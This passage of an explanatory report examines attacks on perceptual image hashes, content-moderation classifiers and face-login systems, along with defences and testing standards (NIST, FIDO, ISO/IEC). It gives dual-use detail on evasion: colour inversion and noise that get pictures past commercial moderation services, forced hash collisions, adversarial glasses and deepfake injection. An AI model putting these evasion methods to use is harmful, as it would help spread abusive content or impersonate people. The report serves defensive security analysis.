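The next obstacle was a second, independent hash, which Apple hadn't mentioned when it first announced the system. Once an account had enough matches, Apple would use this hash to compare low-resolution versions of the matching pictures with the list again. Apple said this was meant to reject harmless pictures that someone had altered to fool NeuralHash.

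The failure of five hashes in Hao's experiment doesn't show that the second hash would have failed to prevent framing. Hao's attacker wanted to evade all five hashes and could test pictures against each one. An attacker trying to frame someone would have to match a particular listed picture on a second hash without being able to compute it. That should be much harder, because almost any large change to the hash is enough for evasion, while a collision has to reproduce the listed picture's hash. The second hash wouldn't have helped against evasion, because a picture that escaped NeuralHash would never reach it.

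Finally, Apple's staff would look at the low-resolution pictures before closing the account or reporting anyone. A reviewer would presumably have noticed that one of Struppek's colliding pictures showed a protest march. But the victim would still have lost some privacy, and Struppek and colleagues warned that attackers could overwhelm the reviewers with false alarms.

They also worried that a government could add political images to the list. Apple planned to use only entries that child safety organisations under at least two governments had submitted independently, and said it would refuse requests to report anything other than abuse images. These safeguards depend on the organisations and on Apple's reviewers, so testing the hash can't show whether they would work.

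Apple withdrew the proposal after strong criticism over privacy and security, so nobody saw how the safeguards worked together in practice. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, and Apple hasn't disclosed what it does there.

### Collisions without an attacker

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran NeuralHash on 202,599 unaltered photos of celebrities' faces and found 12 pairs of clearly different pictures with identical hashes. The first pair turned up after about 70,000 photos. With a perfectly random 96-bit hash, it should have taken about 280 trillion. They found no such pairs in a collection of pictures without people. The researchers say Apple reproduced all the results.

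Faces collide more often because the network represents them similarly. For pictures without people, each bit was 1 about half the time. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, and some bits tended to change together. The hash therefore distinguishes far fewer faces than 96 bits could.

Apple found only three false matches in 100 million, but its test measured something different. Apple compared photographs with a list of abuse images, while Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared every portrait with every other, about 20 billion pairs in all. They estimate from their results that in a collection of a million such portraits, about 0.06% would share a hash with a different picture. If Apple's list consisted of a million similar portraits, a user would need about 50,000 more to expect 30 false matches. Few people have that many such portraits, and real abuse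 images are more varied than celebrity portraits. The result is a good reason to test the hash on realistic pictures of people, but it doesn't show that Apple would have reported many innocent users.

NeuralHash also gave different hashes to about two thirds of the pairs of pictures that the researchers thought should match. That probably overstates how many copies Apple would have missed, because the researchers counted only identical hashes as matches and some of the pairs were separate shots in very similar poses.

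Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel got similar results with PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used 1,152-bit hash, which matches images whose hashes are close enough. Microsoft hasn't disclosed how close they must be, so the researchers tried two thresholds that earlier research had recommended. The stricter threshold matched one pair of different faces and missed 24.1% of the near-duplicates, while the looser one matched 32 pairs and missed 17.8%. A report to the European Parliament had put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion, but they couldn't find an explanation for that figure.

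### Strengthening current hashes

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested evasion on eight neural-network hashes. Attackers who knew everything about the hash succeeded 98.6% of the time on average, compared with 20.6% for attackers without access to its internals. Keeping a hash secret therefore seems to help considerably, but a company can't easily do that if the hash runs on users' devices, as NeuralHash does.

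The researchers' defence, DualShield, lowered these rates to 11.8% and 1.3% without retraining the hashes. With DualShield, a picture's owner adds an invisible alteration before it first appears online, which makes later copies easier to match. When someone uploads a possible copy, the platform adds random noise to both pictures, compares them many times and uses the majority result.

The repeated comparisons also give a guarantee. No change smaller than a certain size can stop the match, where

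guaranteed size = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy pictures that match. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.25 and p is 88.5%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.2 and the guaranteed size is 0.3, about what the researchers achieved.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.3 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture alters each value by only about a fifth of one of the 255 brightness steps. The guarantee therefore covers only tiny changes, not mirroring or cropping, so the measured success rates are more informative.

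DualShield could suit a photographer who wants to find unauthorised copies. It's less useful for abuse images, because their first publisher won't cooperate and the originals are already in circulation. The repeated comparisons could still help with abuse images, but the success rates above are for both parts of DualShield together.

### Moderation labels

Hashes can identify only pictures that are already on a list, so platforms use software to classify what new pictures show. In September 2018, researchers slightly altered a digital photo of crack cocaine heating in a spoon, and the moderation service Clarifai then labelled it safe. Business Standard's article describes only this picture, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how often it succeeds. Clarifai knew of the study but wouldn't say whether it had changed its system.

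Fooling newer services doesn't necessarily require such careful alterations. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 pornographic pictures with ordinary image software and submitted them to three commercial services. The table gives the share of pictures that a service labelled unsafe before the edit and safe after it. For the random black and white dots, the researchers used the strongest setting that kept each picture's similarity to the original at 0.6 or above, where 1 means identical.

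| Edit | Amazon Rekognition | Google SafeSearch | OpenAI omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Inverted colours | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Black and white dots | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

The services evidently have different weaknesses. Inverting the colours worked several times as often on Amazon's service as on the other two, although the researchers counted a picture as safe from Amazon's only if it returned no label at all. A recipient can also recover the original by inverting the colours again, whereas the dots can't be undone.

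The researchers also tested OpenAI's service on sexual, violent and self-harm pictures. Inverting the colours changed 34.7% of the unsafe labels, and self-harm pictures were the easiest to get past the service. They tested hateful memes too, but OpenAI's documentation says that the service checks for hate only in text. It labelled some of the memes unsafe, probably for reasons other than hate, so that result reveals little about hate speech.

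All these tests concern missed labels. *MIRAGE* (2026) proposes using false labels to protect people from unwanted AI edits of their photos. Someone could alter their photo so that an AI image editor's safety filter wrongly flags it as prohibited content. The method designs the alteration on open models and relies on it also working on the editor's private filter. The same technique could presumably make a platform label somebody else's harmless photo as explicit.

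### What reviewers can catch

At a login, a false match lets the attacker in immediately, but a platform can often have someone look at a flagged picture before it closes an account or reports the user. This review works well against forced collisions, because a person can see that the picture is harmless.

Review can produce errors, and users may lose access to their accounts while they wait. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite a false positive rate of 0.12% that Meta reported for 2024, after appeals, and consider it in line with their own estimates. However, Meta's figure is probably a share of the pictures it took action on, while their estimates are shares of all pictures in a collection, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

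Waiting is also difficult when material spreads quickly. After the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, people uploaded millions of copies of the gunman's live video to Facebook. Some edited the video slightly and others re-recorded it, so their copies no longer matched the stored fingerprint. Facebook told the Wall Street Journal that most attempts to trick its image recognition were similarly rudimentary.

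Reviewers help much less against evasion, because they mostly see pictures the software has already labelled. A platform could also have them check random uploads, but if one upload in 100,000 were a listed picture the software had missed, they would have to look at about 100,000 pictures to find one.

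## How much added checks help

A platform that can't have people look at every upload can add another automatic check, and so can a login service. How much that helps depends on whether the second check stops the inputs that get past the first. Suppose a crafted picture passes each of two checks 30% of the time. If passing one makes it no more likely to pass the other, it passes both 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If exactly the same pictures pass both checks, the second achieves nothing and 30% still get through. In general,

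chance of passing both = chance of passing the first × chance of passing the second after passing the first

Most pairs of checks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose half of an attacker's pictures pass each check 60% of the time, and the other half never pass either. Each check lets through 30% on average, but the pair lets through half of 0.6 × 0.6, or 18%. The joint attack by Zhou and colleagues on face matchers and the AMEL liveness model showed a slight overlap of this kind, with 27% to 29% of the pictures fooling both models, compared with the 23% to 25% expected if the results were independent.

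Added checks also turn away more genuine users. If two checks each wrongly reject 3% of genuine users independently, together they reject 1 − 0.97² ≈ 5.9%, and five such checks would reject 14%. If the same people fail every check, for instance because their room is dark, the figure stays at 3%. A service should therefore prefer checks that an attacker must beat in different ways but that genuine users fail for the same few reasons.

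Allowing extra tries can cancel the benefit of adding a second check. If a pair of checks lets through 9% of attacks, an attacker who gets five independent tries will succeed 38% of the time. That is worse for the service than allowing one try at a single check.

### A registered key and a genuine camera

Having a particular device is largely independent of having the right face. In one common arrangement, the user's phone holds a private key and uses it only after matching the owner's face. The service sends a random number, the phone signs it with the key, and the service checks the signature, so the picture never has to leave the phone.

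Requiring a signature from a key stored on the user's phone stops remote impersonation, however good the false face is, because a distant attacker doesn't have the key. It doesn't stop a thief who has the phone, malware that controls it, or an attacker who persuades the service to register a new one. As an invented example, if a criminal who knows people's passwords also steals the phones of one in 500 of them, and can fool the phone's face check 10% of the time, the criminal gets into one in 5,000 of their accounts. Multiplying the two rates is reasonable because stealing a phone doesn't make its face check easier to fool.

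A remembered browser is a much weaker form of binding. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), NIST's rules for logging in to US government systems, doesn't accept a browser cookie as proof that someone has a device. It also distinguishes keys that can't leave the device from keys that users can copy to their other devices. Copying is convenient, but it gives an attacker another place to steal the key.

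If the service compares the faces itself, a signature from the phone shows which phone sent the picture but not that the picture came from its camera. The phone can add an attestation, a signed statement about its hardware and software. An app can also look for a virtual camera or for signs that someone has removed the phone's built-in restrictions. These measures are aimed at injection and don't stop attacks that use printed glasses, masks or screens, because a genuine camera records those too.

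Added checks don't fully stop injection either. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), an early draft of an international standard, assumes that an app can never be sure its data came from a trusted camera. It therefore recommends two kinds of defence, one against the method of injection and one that examines the picture for signs that it is fake. According to the draft, a virtual camera is also harder to install on a phone than on a computer. These checks should therefore help a service that requires a phone app more than one that accepts a selfie through a web page.

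### Prompts, timing and changes of light

Unpredictable prompts defend against video prepared in advance, which is the best video an attacker can make because there is time to remove its flaws. An ISO/IEC draft gives the example of a check that asks the user to turn their head left and right in either order. An attacker can record both orders, so the draft suggests having more than a hundred. Five different movements in random order are enough, since they allow 120 orders. A single prepared video then has less than a 1% chance of showing the right order, and about a 4% chance of doing so at least once in five tries.

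The service has to choose the order of the prompts on its own server and encrypt it on the way to the phone. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the phone could read the prompts early or replace them with easier ones. Some prompts go to the camera instead of the user. For example, the server can make the camera change focus and check that the picture blurs and sharpens at the right moments. The app can also compare the video with readings from the phone's motion sensor.

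A live face swap can follow any prompt, but may do so late. The World Economic Forum study of face-swapping and injection tools identified timing slips as a common failure. It also found that sudden changes of light can expose a swap, because the colour and shadows on the false face don't change in step with the rest of the image. The researchers didn't test the face-swapping tools, so these findings suggest what a service could check for but don't show how many fakes it would catch.

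Response time is also an imperfect way to tell genuine users from face swaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that genuine users respond to a prompt after 0.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds, and that a face swap adds 0.4 seconds. A cut-off at 0.9 seconds catches about 75% of the swaps and rejects about 2% of genuine users. If better software halves the delay, the same cut-off catches only about 25% of the swaps. Genuine users with a slow connection would also look late unless the app recorded the times on the phone, where an attacker might alter them.

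The World Economic Forum recommends that companies selling identity checks use random prompts and brief screen flashes, and that they watch for virtual cameras, new camera drivers and a change of camera during a session. It also advises them to examine the video as the server receives it, because compression often makes the edges of a swapped face more visible. Its other recommendations are to track flicker, drifting edges and mismatched lips from frame to frame, and to tune the software for poor light and slow connections.

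Bank fraud teams should record how long users take to respond, combine this with device and transaction data, and decide in advance what will trigger a further check. Banks should start with account opening, account recovery and large payments, require these features in contracts, and regularly hire testers to attack the system. They should also keep as little face data as possible.

The World Economic Forum recommends giving a short reason for each rejection, such as lip movements that don't match the audio, so that reviewers can decide faster and more consistently. But if the person taking the selfie also saw the reason, an attacker would learn what to fix.

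The recommendations concern deepfakes and would do little against an adversarial pattern worn on a live face. Someone wearing printed glasses responds to prompts at normal speed, and a screen flash lights the glasses along with everything else.

### Limits on tries, hidden scores and a second matcher

Limiting failed logins and hiding match scores hinder an attacker who uses the system's responses to refine a picture, but not one who develops an adversarial pattern on other models or plays a good deepfake.

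A second matcher with a different design and training data is meant to catch patterns that exploit a quirk of the first. It should help most against arbitrary-looking patterns, which transferred worst in the digital tests by Yang and colleagues. But an attacker who expects a second matcher can optimise against several open models at once. A second matcher also would not stop an injected video of the victim, because both matchers would correctly recognise the victim's face.

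The service can't multiply the two matchers' false match rates, because twins and close lookalikes are likely to fool both. If each matcher accepts one stranger in 10,000, the two together will accept more than one in 100 million. Under the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), when a product uses several biometric checks, such as face and voice, laboratories measure the error rates of the combined decision.

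### Making the matcher harder to fool

Developers can also try to strengthen the matcher itself. Kilany and Mahfouz divide such defences into those that change how developers train the model and those that process or inspect the picture before it reaches the model.

The best-known defence of the first kind is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while they train it. They look for the model that minimises

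average over training pictures of [largest error that any change smaller than ε can cause]

For each picture, the training program searches for the most damaging small change, then adjusts the model to handle the changed picture correctly. This is slow because a ten-step search adds ten gradient calculations per picture. Kilany and Mahfouz also warn that a model trained against one kind of attack remains vulnerable to others.

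The simple linear model from earlier shows why. Its input had 10,000 pixels and its mean absolute weight was 0.01, so changing every pixel by 0.01 shifted the score by 1.0. Suppose adversarial training halves the mean absolute weight to 0.005. The same attack now shifts the score by only 0.5. But printed glasses cover about 6.5% of the picture, or 650 pixels, and can change each of them by far more. If the average change is 0.5, the glasses shift the score by 650 × 0.5 × 0.005 ≈ 1.6. Training against small changes everywhere also halves the effect of the glasses, but the remaining shift is still larger than the 1.0 that the small changes caused before training.

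Input randomisation belongs to the second kind. The software shifts, resizes or blurs each picture by a random amount before comparing it, so that a finely tuned pattern no longer lines up. An attacker can respond with expectation over transformation, the method that made patterns survive a camera, and average over these random changes too.

Randomness also gives the attacker a reason to try again. If a crafted picture passes on 20% of the random draws, an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of passing at least once. The service can instead make five draws at each login and accept the picture only if at least three match, which cuts the chance per login to about 6%. This vote helps only if the picture fails more often than it passes. If the attacker improves the picture until it passes 60% of the draws, the vote raises its chance per login from 60% to 68%.

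A detector is a separate model trained to distinguish crafted pictures from ordinary ones. Purification software tries to remove the crafted pattern. Purifying every selfie would also distort genuine ones and cause more false rejections, so Kilany and Mahfouz describe systems that purify only the pictures the detector has flagged. This makes sense for genuine users, but a picture that fools the detector also escapes purification.

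An attacker can build the detector into the search by looking for the picture that maximises

similarity to the victim − λ × detector's suspicion

The constant λ sets the detector's weight. This is the same kind of problem as fooling a matcher and a liveness check together, which attackers have made progress on.

Attacks adapted to a defence often defeat it because the defender has to choose the defence before the attacker chooses an attack. A defence may block every known attack only because those attacks were designed for an undefended model. Once attackers can study the defence, they need to find only one picture that gets through. Keeping the defence secret makes adapting harder, as it does with image hashes, but both are hard to keep secret in software that runs on the user's phone.

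Recent results on face matching are mixed. The blurring matcher that won the 2025 IJCB competition rejected most of the crafted impersonations, but the organisers had made them using an ordinary open model, not the blurred one. An attacker who included the blur in the optimisation would presumably do better. Adversarial training didn't protect matchers from the joint attack by Zhou and colleagues, even though they had made their images without using those matchers. The two experiments used different attacks and thresholds, so they don't show that blurring works better than adversarial training. They do show that a defence that works against one attack can't be assumed to stop another.

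### People, other channels and the way round

A human reviewer is a different kind of second check, because a pattern that fools a face matcher usually looks odd to a person. Reviewers are less useful against a convincing deepfake, and if the service sends them only rejected pictures, they never see the fakes that the matcher accepts. Reviewing accepted pictures too takes a lot of work. Suppose ten of a million accepted logins are fraudulent, and screening software flags eight of them along with 1% of the genuine ones. Reviewers then have to look at about 10,000 genuine selfies to find eight fakes, while the account owners wait. That may be worthwhile before a large payment or a change of phone number, but not for everyday logins.

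Confirmation through another channel stops an attacker who has only the password and a way past the face check. Typically, the service sends a code to the owner's phone and the owner types it into the computer. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires the code to have at least six digits, expire within ten minutes and work only once. An attacker with 100 guesses at six random digits has a 0.01% chance of getting the code right, the same chance that one random stranger has of passing a face check with a false match rate of one in 10,000.

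NIST no longer accepts a prompt that only asks the owner to compare two codes and tap to approve. Attackers had sent people so many of these prompts that some approved one to stop the requests. NIST also rules out email for this purpose. It restricts codes sent over the telephone network and recommends first checking for warning signs, such as a recent change of SIM card. None of these measures stops the real-time phishing that PhotoAuth was designed to prevent.

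The other channel also has to be independent of the face check. The victims of the alleged Aadhaar fraud in Gujarat nominally had two factors, but anyone who got past the face check could change the phone number that received the codes. NIST treats changing a phone number as registering a new means of login, which has its own requirements.

A fallback route works in the opposite way from an added check, because an attacker needs to get through only one of the two. If an attacker gets past the main route 1% of the time and the fallback 5% of the time, and the two are independent,

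chance of getting in = 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 6%

Making the main route ten times as strong lowers this only to 5.1%. The FIDO Alliance uses the same formula for phones that accept any of several enrolled fingers. Enrolling a second finger roughly doubles the false acceptance rate.

Temoshok and colleagues give three ways to recover an account protected by two factors: two recovery codes obtained in different ways, one code plus a login method the user still has, or a repeat of the identity check. In every case the service must notify the owner. A code sent by text message is valid for ten minutes, and one sent by email is valid for a day. Email is therefore acceptable for recovery, even though NIST bars it for confirming a login. This is one reason to ask for two codes.

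The rules require a recovery code for accounts whose owners never went through an identity check, and the service may send that code to a trusted contact. Google's selfie video wouldn't satisfy the rules on its own, but they cover government systems, not Google's consumer accounts.

### The rules in NIST's current guidelines

Temoshok and colleagues allow only limited use of faces and other biometrics, partly because the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks" and partly because a face isn't a secret, since anyone can take a picture of it. The table lists the main rules in the final text of July 2025, SP 800-63B-4. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

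| Subject | Rule | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Use of biometrics | Only in multi-factor login, together with a physical authenticator such as a phone that holds a key | Shall |
| Alternative | Always offer a way to log in without biometrics | Shall |
| False match rate | One in 10,000 or better for every demographic group | Shall |
| False non-match rate | Below 5% | Should |
| Presentation attack detection for faces | Include it | Shall |
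| Presentation attacks accepted in testing | Below 7% | Should |
| Failures in a row before delays begin | At most 5, or 10 with presentation attack detection that meets the rules | Shall |
| Delay before each further try | At least 30 seconds | Shall |
| Failures in a row before the biometric is disabled | At most 50, or 100 with presentation attack detection | Shall |
| Sensor and device | Check their performance and integrity | Should |
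| Place of comparison | On the user's device | Should |
| If a server compares the faces | Authenticate the sensor or device first, and protect the connection | Shall |

The requirement for a physical authenticator matters most because fooling the camera alone is never enough. The protection against injection is only partly mandatory. A service that compares faces on its own server must authenticate the sensor or the device, but NIST only recommends checking that the sensor is sound, which would help expose a virtual camera. NIST prefers comparison on the user's device because an attack on a central system could affect many accounts at once.

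The limits on tries work well against random strangers. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, 100 independent tries would have only a 1% chance of producing a match. The limits protect much less well against someone with a good mask. If a system accepts a certain kind of mask 7% of the time, ten independent tries would have a 52% chance of success. NIST allows ten tries before any delay, and the remaining 90 would take at least 45 minutes. Repeated tries with one mask on one victim tend to give the same result, so the real chance of success in ten tries is probably lower than 52% for most victims and much higher for a few.

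The limits also count only consecutive failures, and NIST recommends ignoring earlier failures once the owner logs in successfully. A flatmate, or anyone else with regular access to the phone, could try four times a day, and the owner's next login would reset the count. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, they would have about a 14% chance of getting in within a year if the tries were independent. A separate cap on failures per month would limit these repeated attempts.

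### What laboratories test

NIST recommends testing against presentation attacks with ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for such tests. Laboratories make several kinds of fakes, such as prints or masks, show them to the camera and count how many the system accepts. The standard doesn't cover injection attacks, which Li and colleagues used to beat a company that had passed tests under it.

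The FIDO Alliance builds on this standard and sets pass marks. The test laboratory iBeta (2022) explains that FIDO tests the whole system, including the face matcher, so an attack counts as a success only if the system also accepts the false face as the right person. The first four rows below apply to biometric login on the user's own device, and the last two to remote identity proofing.

| FIDO level | People in the accuracy test | Limit on false acceptances | Limit on false rejections | Limit on accepted attacks, per kind of object |
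|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |
| Identity proofing, level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7%, and 4% overall |
| Identity proofing, level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 5% or 7%, depending on how the system reads the document's photo | 7%, and 4% overall |

Another passage in the same document assigns the 0.01% limit to levels 2 and 2+ instead of 1+ and 2+. The table is probably right, because it fits the number of people tested at each level. Comparing 25 people with one another gives 300 pairs, and if none of them falsely match, the 3/n rule puts the false match rate below about 1%. Comparing 245 people gives 29,890 pairs, enough to show a rate below about 0.01%. At the levels with fewer people, the manufacturer has to claim a rate of 0.01% or lower and supply its own test data.

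The attack tests use six simpler and eight more difficult kinds of false object, each based on 15 people. The tests have included deepfake videos since 2023. With so few people, an average can hide a serious weakness. A login product that accepted one kind of mask every time for one of the 15 people, and never for the others, would have an acceptance rate of 6.7% for that kind of mask, which meets even the stricter limit. A product that accepted every kind of object for that one person would at least fail the additional 4% limit for identity proofing.

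Injection gets much less scrutiny. FIDO requires makers of identity-proofing products to document their protections against it. The laboratory checks the documents but doesn't have to attack the product, although the FIDO Alliance says future versions of the requirements may require attacks. The biometric requirements for login products have no comparable rule.

The European specification CEN/TS 18099, CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), addresses that gap. It was approved in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years. Demand for it grew partly because liveness checks had improved. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta, the director of a test laboratory, said that the best liveness checks easily recognise a screen, which encourages attackers to bypass the camera. According to SIS's *Biometric data injection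 attack detection* (2026), the specification covers tests with genuine users and injected data but not presentation attacks. A product that has passed only this test may therefore still accept a mask.

The ISO/IEC draft is meant to continue the European work. At its middle level, the laboratory spends 25 working days on the product and tries at least ten kinds of false data and two methods of injection. At the highest level, it spends at least 30 days and tries at least 15 kinds and three methods. The draft judges products by individual successful attacks rather than by an acceptance rate. One success reveals a weakness, and repeating it shows that an attacker could exploit the weakness. This suits crafted inputs better than an average does, because an attacker needs only one that works.

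ISO/IEC then score each successful attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment and access needed to develop it and to repeat it. An attack that takes an expert 20 days to develop gets 6 points for time and 5 for skill. If a moderately skilled person can repeat it in two days, it gets 4 more points for time and 2 for skill, for a total of 17. The other criteria may add points, including for how hard it is to obtain the victim's picture. Attacks with 10 to 19 points count as basic, so a product vulnerable to this one would probably fail at the middle level. An attack with 40 points or more wouldn't count against the product at that level.

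None of these schemes clearly requires testing with inputs optimised against a face matcher. The ISO/IEC draft's definition of a modified sample is broad enough to include them, and the laboratory can choose its attacks. But the draft's main list of examples has only recordings, deepfakes and AI-generated data. A product can also meet FIDO's pass marks without being tested against an optimised object.

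A laboratory could add crafted glasses or face patches to its tests as another kind of false object, with unaltered prints for comparison. If the attack failed on all 15 attacker-victim pairs tested, the laboratory could conclude only that it works on fewer than about one pair in five.
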